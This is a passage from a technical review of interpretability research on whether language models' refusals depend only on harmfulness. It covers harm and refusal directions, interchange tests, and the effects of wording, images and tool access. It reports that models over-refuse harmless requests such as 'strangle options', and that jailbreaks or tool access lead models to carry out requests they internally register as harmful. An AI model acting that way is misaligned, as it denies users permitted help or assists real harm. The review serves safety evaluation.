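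For the hospital, this method could narrow the dosage claim to the prompts where it holds, and a classifier could send all other requests to a pharmacist. The tester would have to find this group of prompts on one sample, certify it on another, and count the classifier's mistakes in the failure rate. Li and colleagues also discard every input that the model answers incorrectly before they begin, which a deployed assistant can't do.

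### Proofs instead of samples

A proof can cover every input without sampling. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible inputs are few enough to check them all, but the aim was to see whether understanding the network could shorten the proof.

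The networks put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. The proofs use this description to simplify the calculation, and use the worst possible value for anything it leaves unexplained. Causal scrubbing resamples the unexplained parts instead, so it shows what usually happens but can't rule out a bad case.

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
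|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most combinations | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The middle proof works because, in this kind of network, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee a correct answer on the full input. It takes about four million times less computation than checking every input. However, it does not establish correct answers for nearly 5% of inputs, even though the networks get fewer than 0.1% wrong.

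These proofs concern accuracy, so they don't establish a causal abstraction by themselves. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues argue that a short proof with a tight bound is evidence of understanding, because such a proof must exploit structure in the network.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a proof about mechanism. It uses automated verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full network on every input in a continuous region, or under every replacement of activations within a continuous range. Its experiments cover only vision models.

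The main obstacle to larger proofs is that worst-case errors compound. Suppose each layer adds an error of 1 and can double the error it receives. After ten layers, the worst-case error is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. When they approximated each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound too loose to be useful.

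Another obstacle is that someone has to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers using a single list of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, this method gave meaningful bounds only within individual MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately), and the bound for the whole model was too weak to be informative. The bounds available for an assistant that a hospital might use are therefore statistical.

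According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token. These methods suit claims about a short output, such as the number a model writes after "Dose in mg:". A claim about a long answer needs a score for the whole text and a high-level model that predicts how an intervention should change that text.

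## Stating formally that refusal depends only on harmfulness

Two testers could disagree about whether a response is a refusal or whether a request is harmful, so they have to define both terms precisely before a test could refute the claim that refusal depends only on harmfulness.

### Which refusals count

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of refusal: those based on safety or policy, those where the model lacks an ability, those where the request is too vague or incomplete, and over-refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request for no good reason. An assistant with no access to airline websites, for example, will decline to book a flight. If that counts as a refusal, the claim that refusal depends only on harmfulness is false for a reason unrelated to safety.

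These kinds of refusal also seem to differ inside the network. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction they found for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague and unsupported requests.

It is better to restrict the claim to certain inputs than to rely on the reasons the model gives for refusing. Before the model runs, people choose requests that are clear and that the model can carry out, and every refusal of those requests counts. If the restriction relied on the model's stated reasons, a counterexample could be excluded because the model attributed a safety refusal to missing information. Refusals of harmless requests must be included because they would refute the claim, and excluding them would make it nearly true by definition.

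The tester also needs a rule for recognising a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) search responses for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) have another language model look for a sentence in which the assistant says it can't, won't or may not do what the user asked. Both rules can miss a response that changes the subject or leaves out the dangerous part without saying so. Zhang and colleagues also run each prompt ten times, because a model may refuse it on some runs and not on others. For simplicity, we assume below that refusal is a yes-or-no variable and that the model always responds to a prompt in the same way.

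### Three meanings of "harmfulness"

"Harmful" could refer to a human label, the developer's policy or the model's own internal estimate. Each gives a different claim, and a model can satisfy one while violating the others:

| Request | Human label | Policy | Model's estimate | Response | Claims this contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | Harmless | Allowed | Harmful | Refuses | Human label, policy |
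| A poison recipe disguised as chemistry homework | Harmful | Forbidden | Harmless | Answers | Human label, policy |
| "Should I contest this parking fine?", where the policy bans legal advice | Harmless | Forbidden | Harmless | Refuses | Human label, estimate |
| A request for a phishing email, with a jailbreak | Harmful | Forbidden | Harmful | Answers | All three |

The claim about human labels is the most useful for safety, provided the labels are right. If the claim about policy is true, the model follows its developer's rules, which may forbid harmless things or allow harmful ones. The claim about the internal estimate is the least informative about outcomes, because it remains true of a model that anyone can fool by presenting a harmful request as homework. But it would rule out a model that recognises a request as harmful and helps anyway. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks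 cause this by weakening the signal to refuse while leaving the estimate of harmfulness largely intact.

The claim about the estimate can support the claim about human labels if there is separate evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the estimate matches the human label on 97% of requests and refusal follows the estimate on 98%, then refusal matches the label on at least 95%. Splitting the claim this way also shows what to fix, since inaccurate estimates need a different fix from refusals that don't follow the estimate.

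The model's estimate of harmfulness needs a definition that doesn't mention refusal. If it meant "whatever makes the model refuse", the claim would be true of every model. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a question to the request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" A model that considers the request harmful should answer yes, even though it would normally refuse. Shifting the activations along their harmfulness direction made models more likely to answer yes when the request was harmless, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce "No".

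There may be more than one candidate for the model's estimate of harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal drew on a narrow sense of harm in one model and on broader moral content in another.

### The claim and its rivals as high-level models

The simplest high-level model has one arrow:

harmfulness → refusal, with the rule "refuse if the request is harmful".

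A slightly longer one adds the model's decision:

harmfulness → decision → refusal.

The two make the same predictions for ordinary prompts and for interchanges of harmfulness. The longer one also predicts what happens when the tester interchanges only the decision. If the base prompt asks how to boil an egg and the decision comes from a prompt about poisoning a dog, the model should refuse to explain how to boil an egg. If asked, it should still say that the egg question is harmless. Without this test, a tester might find the decision and label it "harmfulness", just as "dose about to be given" could be mistaken for "weight band".

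The longer model also helps locate unwanted influences. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the middle layers detect harm in a way that several languages share, while later layers produce the refusal unevenly across languages. In such a model, language affects refusal after the model has assessed the harm.

Rival high-level models add further causes of refusal:

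- **Alarming wording.** The model refuses if a request is harmful or contains words like "bomb". In all eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, adding one unrelated harm word to a request made refusal more likely.
- **Persona.** The response depends on who the prompt says is involved. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies persona prompts as a source of false refusals, along with changes of phrasing.
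- **Language.** The model refuses a request in English and grants its translation.
- **Channel.** The response depends on how the request arrives. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank image to text requests and found that several models refused more often.
- **Topic.** The model avoids certain subjects altogether. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, looked for the concepts behind refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and interpreted the two dimensions they found as harmfulness and topic. They had fixed the number of dimensions at two beforehand, so the result doesn't show that there are only two.

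The blank-image results suggest that some rivals need a graded harmfulness variable. Attaching the image raised refusals of harmless but risky-sounding requests by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models, but raised refusals of plainly neutral requests by at most two points in three of the four. This looks like a lower threshold for refusing. For example, a model might score harmfulness from 0 to 1 and refuse above 0.6, or above 0.4 when there is an image. The image then matters only for requests that score between 0.4 and 0.6. A test that used only obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests would not detect this effect, and a high-level model in which harmfulness is either "yes" or "no" could not express it.

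### What "only" adds

The word "only" turns the claim into a condition on everything except harmfulness. Choose a layer that every path from prompt to response passes through, and let R(h, u) be the network's response when a tester sets the harmfulness variable to h and the rest of that layer to u. The claim has two parts:

- R(harmful, u) is a refusal and R(harmless, u) is an answer.
- R(h, u) = R(h, u′) for every h and every u and u′.

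The second part, the exclusivity claim, is that nothing besides harmfulness affects refusal. It rules out any effect of wording, persona, language, channel, topic or any factor nobody thought to list, so testing it requires the interventions on the remainder described earlier. But one pair of equally harmful requests that get different responses is enough to refute it.

Goyal and colleagues assume a statistical version of this condition, in which the rest of the input gives no further information about the model's behaviour once we know the values of the mediating concepts. This version is weaker because it holds even for a network that responds only to alarming wording, if harm and alarming wording always coincide in the data.

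The condition allows anything to affect refusal *through* harmfulness, so the meaning of "harmful" matters here too. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten words that one of their models was most sensitive to, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. It may therefore have judged the whole request to be harmful. If so, the word's effect is evidence against the claim that refusal depends only on harmfulness as humans label it, but not against the claim that refusal depends only on the model's own estimate of harmfulness.

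With these choices made, the claim about human labels could look like this:

| Part of the claim | Refusal example |
|---|---|
| 1. Variables and rules | Harmfulness, decision and refusal, each yes or no. The decision copies harmfulness, and refusal copies the decision. No other variable appears in the rules. |
| 2. Meanings and labels | A request is harmful if at least two of three trained labellers judge that a full answer would help someone cause serious harm. They label every request before the model runs. Refusal means withholding the help requested, whatever the phrasing. |
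| 3. Permitted alignment maps | Harmfulness: at most eight directions in one early layer, at the last token of the request. Decision: at most eight directions in one later layer, at the last token of the prompt. |
| 4. Inputs | Clear requests that the model can carry out, including borderline ones. Wording, persona, language, topic and channel each vary separately from harmfulness. |
| 5. Intervention distribution | Base and source come independently from every combination of these factors, all equally common. A third of the interventions interchange harmfulness, a third the decision, and a third everything in the early layer except harmfulness. |
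| 6. Agreement and threshold | The same refusal or answer as the high-level model in at least 99% of each kind of intervention, and at least 95% within each combination. |
| 7. Version and setting | One named release with its usual system prompt and no randomness in how it picks words. |

This claim concerns whether the model refuses, not how. It allows the model to turn down a fraudster curtly and someone in distress gently.

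### A network that refuses harmful or alarming requests

Suppose a network refuses a request if it is harmful or alarmingly worded. An early layer stores separately whether each is true, and a later layer stores only whether at least one is. The claim that refusal depends only on harmfulness is then false, but a test may miss this, depending on its prompts.

There are four kinds of request:

| | Calm wording | Alarming wording |
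|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "How do I boil an egg?" | "How do I kill a Python process?" |
| **Harmful** | "How can I get my neighbour's new bank card sent to me?" | "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" |

First, suppose the dataset contains only egg questions and dog questions, so that harmfulness and alarming wording always coincide. The tester finds the variable in the later layer and labels it "harmfulness". When the tester interchanges it, the model always responds to the base prompt as it would to the source prompt. In this dataset, the model refuses the source prompt exactly when that prompt is harmful, so the IIA is 100%. The label "harmful or alarming" would also give 100%, because IIA compares only outputs and both labels imply the same outputs here.

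Suppose the dataset contains all four kinds of request in equal numbers and the tester draws base and source independently, so that all 16 combinations are equally likely. The next table compares the mislabelled variable with the network's real harmfulness variable, which is in the early layer. Bold marks a disagreement with the high-level model.

| Source | Base | Combinations | Prediction | "Harmful or alarming" replaced | Harmfulness replaced |
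|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Any | 8 | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, calm | Calm | 2 | Answer | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, calm | Alarming | 2 | Answer | Answers | **Refuses** |
| Harmless, alarming | Calm | 2 | Answer | **Refuses** | Answers |
| Harmless, alarming | Alarming | 2 | Answer | **Refuses** | **Refuses** |

Each variable agrees with the prediction in 12 of the 16 combinations, an IIA of 75%, but they fail for different reasons. When the tester moves the mislabelled variable from the Python question to the egg question, the network refuses to explain how to boil an egg, because the variable also carries the alarm about "kill". When the tester moves the correct variable from the egg question to the dog question, the network still refuses, because the dog question contains "poison".

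To tell these faults apart, take the tests with a harmless source and sort the failures by the wording of each prompt:

| Failure rate | "Harmful or alarming" replaced | Harmfulness replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Source calm | 0% | 50% |
| Source alarming | 100% | 50% |
| Base calm | 50% | 0% |
| Base alarming | 50% | 100% |

If the failures depend on the source prompt's wording, the located variable carries more than harmfulness, and the tester should look for one that carries only harmfulness, perhaps in an earlier layer. If they depend on the base prompt's wording, the variable may be the right one, but something outside it also causes refusals, so the high-level model needs another arrow from wording to refusal. A real network may have both problems, and its failure rates would then depend on both prompts.

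Neither repair makes the original claim true. The network refuses the Python question even without an intervention, so its ordinary responses also match the high-level model on only 75% of these prompts. If they had matched on every prompt, a low IIA would have been evidence of a bad alignment map instead.

#### Why a higher score can favour the wrong variable

The scores of other variables show how much depends on the dataset:

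| Activations replaced | Harm and alarm coincide | Four equal groups | Four groups, minus harmless requests that the network refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful or alarming" | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Harmfulness | 75% | 75% | 89% |
| Alarming wording | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 56% |

When harmfulness and alarming wording coincide in the data, the correct variable scores lower than the mislabelled one and no higher than alarming wording. An alignment search that maximises IIA on such data would therefore select the wrong variable. With four equal groups, the correct and mislabelled variables tie.

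The last column gives the scores when the tester first discards every prompt on which the network's ordinary response differs from the high-level model's. Researchers often filter prompts in a similar way so that they study only cases where the network can do the task. Here the filter removes the Python questions, which are the only evidence against the claim in ordinary use, so the mislabelled variable scores 100% again.

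Adding a few crossed prompts doesn't help much either. If 2% of the prompts are harmless but alarming and the rest are split evenly between egg and dog questions, the mislabelled variable scores 98% and the correct one 74%. So the groups should be the same size, or the tester should report a separate score for each.

Li and colleagues' method for finding inputs on which a claim holds would also separate the two faults, as long as the tester skips the step that discards wrong answers. For the mislabelled variable, it would find one large group containing everything except the harmless but alarming requests. For the correct variable, it would find two overlapping groups, calm requests and harmful requests. The harmful group is uninformative because harmfulness never varies within it. The calm group supports a narrower claim, true of this network, that *among calmly worded requests*, refusal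 depends only on harmfulness.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to build on such results by assigning different high-level models to different parts of the input space. In this example, "refuse if harmful" would cover the calm requests and "always refuse" the alarming ones. Muratore and Mathis offer another way to write the repaired claim, as a gated rule. If the base is calm, the source's harmfulness determines the response. Otherwise, the base keeps its own response. With the correct variable, this rule would score 100% on all four groups.

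### Should refusal depend only on harmfulness?

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant what dose of a drug would be fatal, and an anonymous user asks a public chatbot the same question. If the labellers see only the request, the claim requires the model to refuse both or answer both, which may be the wrong policy.

One solution is to let labellers see the whole conversation and the system prompt, so that they can label the same question harmless on the ward and harmful elsewhere. The setting can then affect refusal by changing harmfulness, which the claim allows. But this makes the claim harder to test, because testers can no longer assume that harmfulness stays the same when they change the setting.

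The alternative is to add authorisation as a separate variable, with the rule "refuse if the request is harmful and the user lacks authorisation for it". Authorisation would have to mean something the hospital has verified, since anyone can type "I'm a nurse". A developer could also list requests that the model must refuse regardless of who asks.

Existing models may respond to the wrong parts of the context. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 words that they thought might make one model less likely to refuse, including words about authorisation, education and defence. None of the groups of words had that effect. Words about style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", lowered refusal of harmful requests by about 19 percentage points. Ignoring the word "authorised" may be sensible, because adding it to a prompt doesn't authorise anything, but giving more help with a harmful request because the user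 wants a whimsical answer is much harder to defend.

The blank-image study offers a test for less obvious cases. It considers that people may attach images more often to risky requests, which could make extra caution reasonable. But a policy based on whether there is an image shouldn't depend on which uninformative image it is, and refusal changed with the blank image's colour and size. In the three models that refused more often with a blank image, telling them to ignore it removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

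A dependence that passes this test could still be unacceptable. If a model refused more requests from users who mentioned a particular nationality, however they phrased it, that dependence would pass. Even if nationality did correlate with misuse, that wouldn't settle whether the model should treat those users differently.

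## Testing whether refusal depends only on harmfulness

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. This does not show what the decision depends on, because the direction might represent harmfulness, alarming wording, or only the decision itself.

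### Two tokens, two variables

Zhao and colleagues looked for harmfulness and refusal separately in three chat models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). A chat system wraps each request in a template, which puts a few marker tokens between the request and the reply. Activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the prompt can both carry information about the whole request.

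To find out what information each token position holds, the researchers used harmful requests that the model had granted and harmless requests that it had refused. They compared the activations of these requests with two averages, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it granted. At the request's last token, the activations resembled the average that matched the request's harmfulness. At the prompt's last token, they resembled the average that matched whether the model had refused.

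The difference between the averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet adding either one to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

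Both directions can cause refusals, so a test that only counts refusals can't tell them apart. The reply-inversion test from the last section can. When the model is asked whether a request could cause harm, the harmfulness direction pushes it towards "Certainly" (it could) and the refusal direction pushes it towards "No".

The harmfulness direction can't simply be a push towards negative replies, because it produces refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a word that a push towards refusing would favour.

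A later replication attempt had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a second run on Llama, which controlled the size of the added vector and compared the harm direction with random ones, adding the harm direction reversed no replies.

#### When refusal goes against the model's own estimate

Zhao and colleagues also turned the activations at the request's last token into a classifier. It calls a request harmful if, averaged over the layers, its activations are closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. They ran it on requests where the model had responded wrongly:

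| Model | Harmless requests the model refused: share classified as harmless | Harmful requests the model granted: share classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | 91.6% | 54.6% |

Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy, and how to "sever" one's employment. In most such cases, the request's activations fell among those of harmless requests, but the model still refused.

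If the classifier reads the estimate that the model uses, refusal doesn't depend only on that estimate in any of the three models. But the classifier is a probe, and a probe can read information that the model doesn't use in its decision. The model might base its refusals on a different estimate, one that the word "strangle" does distort. The researchers also picked the requests behind these percentages because the model got them wrong, so the percentages don't show how often refusal and the estimate disagree in ordinary use.

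"Harmfulness" may not be a single variable either. When Zhao and colleagues calculated separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of risk, the refusal directions were nearly the same, but the harmfulness directions varied more. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A tester who maps harmfulness to one direction will therefore miss some of it, and may mistake the missing part for an influence other than harm.

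### A rank sweep on OLMo-3

The closest thing to a direct test of the claim is an interchange experiment that Reblitz-Richardson ran on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The experiment appears in a single-author preprint from September 2026, and the main causal test covers only this model. But Reblitz-Richardson published the plan before running the tests and has released the data behind the results.

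The experiment asks how much of what the model represents about right and wrong affects its decision to refuse. It works as follows:

1. Write pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one illustrative pair, the user wants help embezzling from an employer without getting caught, or help handling the employer's funds honestly and keeping clean records. The final analysis uses 42 pairs.
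2. Compare the model's activations on moral and neutral sentences to find up to 16 "moral directions", ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for.
3. Swap activations between the two requests in a pair and measure how far this moves two scores just before the reply begins. One score is the position of the activations along a refusal direction. The other is their position along a direction that separates approving moral judgments from disapproving ones.
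4. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part of the activations that lies along the first k moral directions.

The result for each score is the share of the full effect that the partial swap reproduces:

R(k) = (effect of swapping the first k moral directions) / (effect of swapping everything).

If refusal drew on moral content as broadly as moral judgment does, the two shares should rise together as k grows. They didn't:

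| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Swapping a single harm direction, calculated from harmful and harmless requests, reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than swapping all 16 moral directions together. This is possible because the harm direction lies largely outside the space they span. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and makes little use of the other moral content, although that content is present in the model and affects its moral judgment.

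#### What the sweep says about "only"

If this conclusion is right, it rules out broad moral disapproval as an alternative to harmfulness. A claim that refusal depends *only* on harmfulness also has to rule out every other influence, and the results support that much less well. The 16 moral directions reproduce 0.24 of the effect on the refusal score, so about three-quarters of the effect lies outside them. The harm direction does only a little better, leaving about two-thirds unexplained.

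The unexplained part could still be due to harmfulness, since Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that one direction won't capture all of it. It could also be due to wording, because the harmful request in the example contains "embezzle" and "without getting caught" and the harmless version doesn't. As with the egg questions and dog questions, harm and alarming words change together, so we can't tell from this experiment which one changed the score.

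There are also reasons to be cautious about the gap between refusal and moral judgment:

- **The sample is small.** In the paper's one direct comparison of the two, the gap is 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Resolving it would take about 140 pairs.
- **Only half of the result was repeated.** The 42 pairs combine an original set of 23 with 19 new ones. The new pairs gave refusal shares of 0.05, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.20, a similar shape, though by themselves they were too few to settle the matter. The figures for moral judgment come from a set of pairs that all the analyses share, so the new pairs didn't test them again.
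- **Two estimates of harm's role disagree.** In the original 23 pairs, the harm direction alone moved refusal almost as much as a three-dimensional moral subspace did (0.026 against 0.028), which suggests that the moral effect is nearly all harm. But about half of the effect remained after the author removed the harm direction from that subspace. The remainder is smaller than the experiment could reliably detect.
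- **The score isn't a refusal.** It is a position along a direction, and the swaps show that this position moves. They don't show that the model's reply changes.

The last point matters more than usual for OLMo-3, because it often doesn't refuse harmful requests. Given a series of similar requests with increasingly harmful intentions, it refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones. On a different set of 100 harmful requests, it refused 62. If "harmful" means what human labellers call harmful, the model's ordinary behaviour is enough to show that the claim fails, without examining its internals.

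Another experiment in the same paper did measure replies. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral-judgment direction from one layer, OLMo-3 refused 74 of those 100 requests instead of 62, and no refusals became answers. Removing any of five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgment may have some influence on refusal after all, or the direction may lie close to whatever produces the decision. The paper doesn't establish which.

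### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The same preprint reports smaller tests on three other models, and they don't agree with one another:

| Model | Refusal: moral directions | Refusal: harm direction alone | Moral judgment: moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | not given | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | about 0.66 |

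In Llama, the moral directions account for as much of the effect on refusal as of the effect on moral judgment. This doesn't seem to be because harm is spread over several directions, since the moral content that drove Llama's refusals overlapped no more with four harm directions than with four directions for positive and negative sentiment. So the claim that refusal depends only on harmfulness appears to be false for Llama, even if it is limited to moral content.

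Qwen falls in between. Its refusals depend on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few for the author to tell whether the refusals depend on moral content as broadly as its judgments do.

The choice of layer affects these comparisons. Llama's decision seems to form early. Moving Llama towards a harmless request had a clear effect at layers 8 to 14 but not at layer 16, where moving it towards a harmful request still raised the refusal score. Reblitz-Richardson therefore used layer 12, and acknowledges that other layers from 8 to 14 would have been possible. At layer 12, OLMo-3's gap between refusal and judgment is 0.10, far smaller than at layer 16, so the contrast with Llama there comes mostly from Llama's much higher refusal figure.

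The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, is correlational because no interchange test was run on it. At the end of the request, its refusal and harm directions are almost identical (cosine 0.98), but both come from overlapping sets of requests, so they could hardly have differed. Within the reasoning, where the overlap is less of a problem, the cosine is 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm.

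The model's reasoning also affects whether it refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted a passage arguing that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused all seven requests tested. This could count against the claim if harmfulness is defined by human standards, since the requests were still harmless, but it could support the claim if harmfulness means the model's own estimate of harm, which the passage may have raised.

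### What else changes refusal

#### Wording

The requests about strangling options and severing employment are examples of a general weakness, which is that harm-related words can lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues' results with added harm words also suggest this. It is unclear whether a word like "strangle" raises the model's estimate of harm or triggers a refusal without doing so.

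Zhao and colleagues' classifier supports the second explanation for most of the harmless requests that their models refused. Zhang and colleagues' evidence supports the first, because in the refusals they examined, the model usually treated the added word as part of the request. The two studies used different models and different kinds of wording, so both may be right.

#### The kind of request

Some refusals have little to do with harm. Joad and colleagues calculated refusal directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

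Adding each of these directions had much the same effect on whether the models refused. The researchers used 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal, chosen so that each model initially refused 50% of each half. In Gemma, adding the direction for incomplete questions raised refusals to 92% for the requests that called for one and 94% for the others. The hate-speech direction raised both to 100%. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, which could be a moral objection, a professional disclaimer or a confused request for more information.

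This fits the longer of the two high-level models in the last section, which gives the decision its own variable. But that model would also need arrows into the decision from other causes, such as missing information or a lack of ability. The match between directions is weaker evidence at the highest settings, because their effects can hardly differ once a model refuses nearly everything. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete questions was an exception and left both rates close to 50%.

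The restricted version of the claim covers only clear requests that the model can carry out, so some of these refusals fall outside it. But it does cover "What is your system prompt?", which is clear and which the model could answer. Most people would also call that question harmless. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* that Gemma-2-9B refused or deflected all of their questions of this type. The direction separating these questions from ordinary ones was about 75 degrees away from the direction separating harmful requests from ordinary ones.

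They then added the harmful-request direction while the model was responding to questions about itself. The model still mostly refused, but its stated reasons changed. The frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. In one reply, the model refused to assist in illegal activities, although the user had only asked to see its safety guidelines.

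The experiment used ten questions, so the exact figures mean little. But it adds causal evidence for the last section's advice not to sort refusals by the reasons the model gives, because an intervention can change those reasons while the model still refuses.

#### Persona and language

There is little evidence on whether refusal depends on persona. Reblitz-Richardson removed a "persona" direction from OLMo-3 and changed the response to only one request in 100. However, that direction distinguishes text in an assistant's voice from neutral text, not who the user claims to be. The preprint also reports that OLMo-3's compliance with borderline requests varied across four persona instructions, but not by how much. A proper test would change only the user's stated identity and have labellers judge separately whether that identity makes the request more or less harmful.

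A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer from one language to another, which suggests that models don't build a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Refusal rates can still differ between languages, because the same mechanism can receive a weaker signal or, as in the multilingual model described in the last section, produce the refusal less reliably at the end.

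#### Access to tools

The largest effect comes from giving the model tools, such as functions that send messages or modify files. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, presented the same harmful requests to eight open models under several conditions. They took the requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, and averaged the results over three versions of the instructions. Refusal fell in every model, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Three of the models show the range:

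| Model | Conversation only | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instruction to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Describing the model as an agent without giving it tools made little consistent difference to refusal. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for an ordinary written answer.

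This drop is hard to defend on the grounds that the requests became less harmful, because carrying out a harmful action is usually worse than describing it. A model that responded only to harm should refuse at least as often when it has tools. Part of the drop may come from the method. The wording of the prompts differed slightly between conditions, and a language model judged the conversational replies, while a program looked for the relevant tool calls. These differences seem unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%, but they could matter for the smaller drops.

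Rodríguez and colleagues then asked whether the models fail to notice the harm or notice it and act anyway. A harm direction from ordinary conversation still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present. Given one random request of each kind, the direction ranked the harmful one higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Among requests with similar harm scores, the models refused less often when they had tools, especially if the score was low. In the third of requests with the lowest scores, the gap was 43 to 98 percentage points. The researchers conclude that tools raise the threshold at which a model refuses.

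This would be a counterexample to the claim about the model's own estimate if a given score meant the same thing with and without tools, since the same estimate would then lead to different responses. It may not, because the harm directions calculated in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. The researchers also measured harm at the last position before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal, so the harm score may partly measure refusal. Repeating the comparison at the last token of the request would better test whether the threshold has moved.

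### Which version of the claim survives

If human labels define "harmful", the claim is strictly false for essentially every model in these studies. Some refuse harmless requests because of a single word, many comply with harmful ones, and all eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refuse less when they have tools. None of these experiments scores refusals against the developer's written policy, so they don't test the version of the claim that defines "harmful" by that policy.

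The evidence against the version about the model's own estimate of harmfulness is slightly weaker, because it depends on reading that estimate correctly. This version fails in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 if the classifier is right, and in eight more recent models if the tool comparison is right. Both methods would have to be wrong for it to hold in all these models, which is possible but not something a safety case should assume.

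The evidence supports two weaker claims. First, harmfulness is *a* cause of refusal. Steering shows this most clearly in Llama 3, and the swaps in OLMo-3 show it for the internal refusal score. Second, and tentatively, refusal in OLMo-3 depends more on harm than on other moral content, though this does not seem to hold in Llama-3.1.

A narrower claim might also hold well enough to be useful, such as "for plainly worded requests in ordinary conversation, refusal follows harmfulness at least 95% of the time." In conversation without tools, seven of the eight models refused at least 89% of the AgentHarm requests, so this claim could be true of some models. To support it, researchers would need to set the threshold in advance and test harmless requests as well.

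### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes everything except harmfulness inside the network and checks whether the model's replies stay the same. Reblitz-Richardson came close with one swap that exchanged everything outside the moral subspace. This reproduced about three-quarters of the effect on refusal. But the swap was between a harmful request and a harmless one, so it also moved any information about harm that the subspace had missed.

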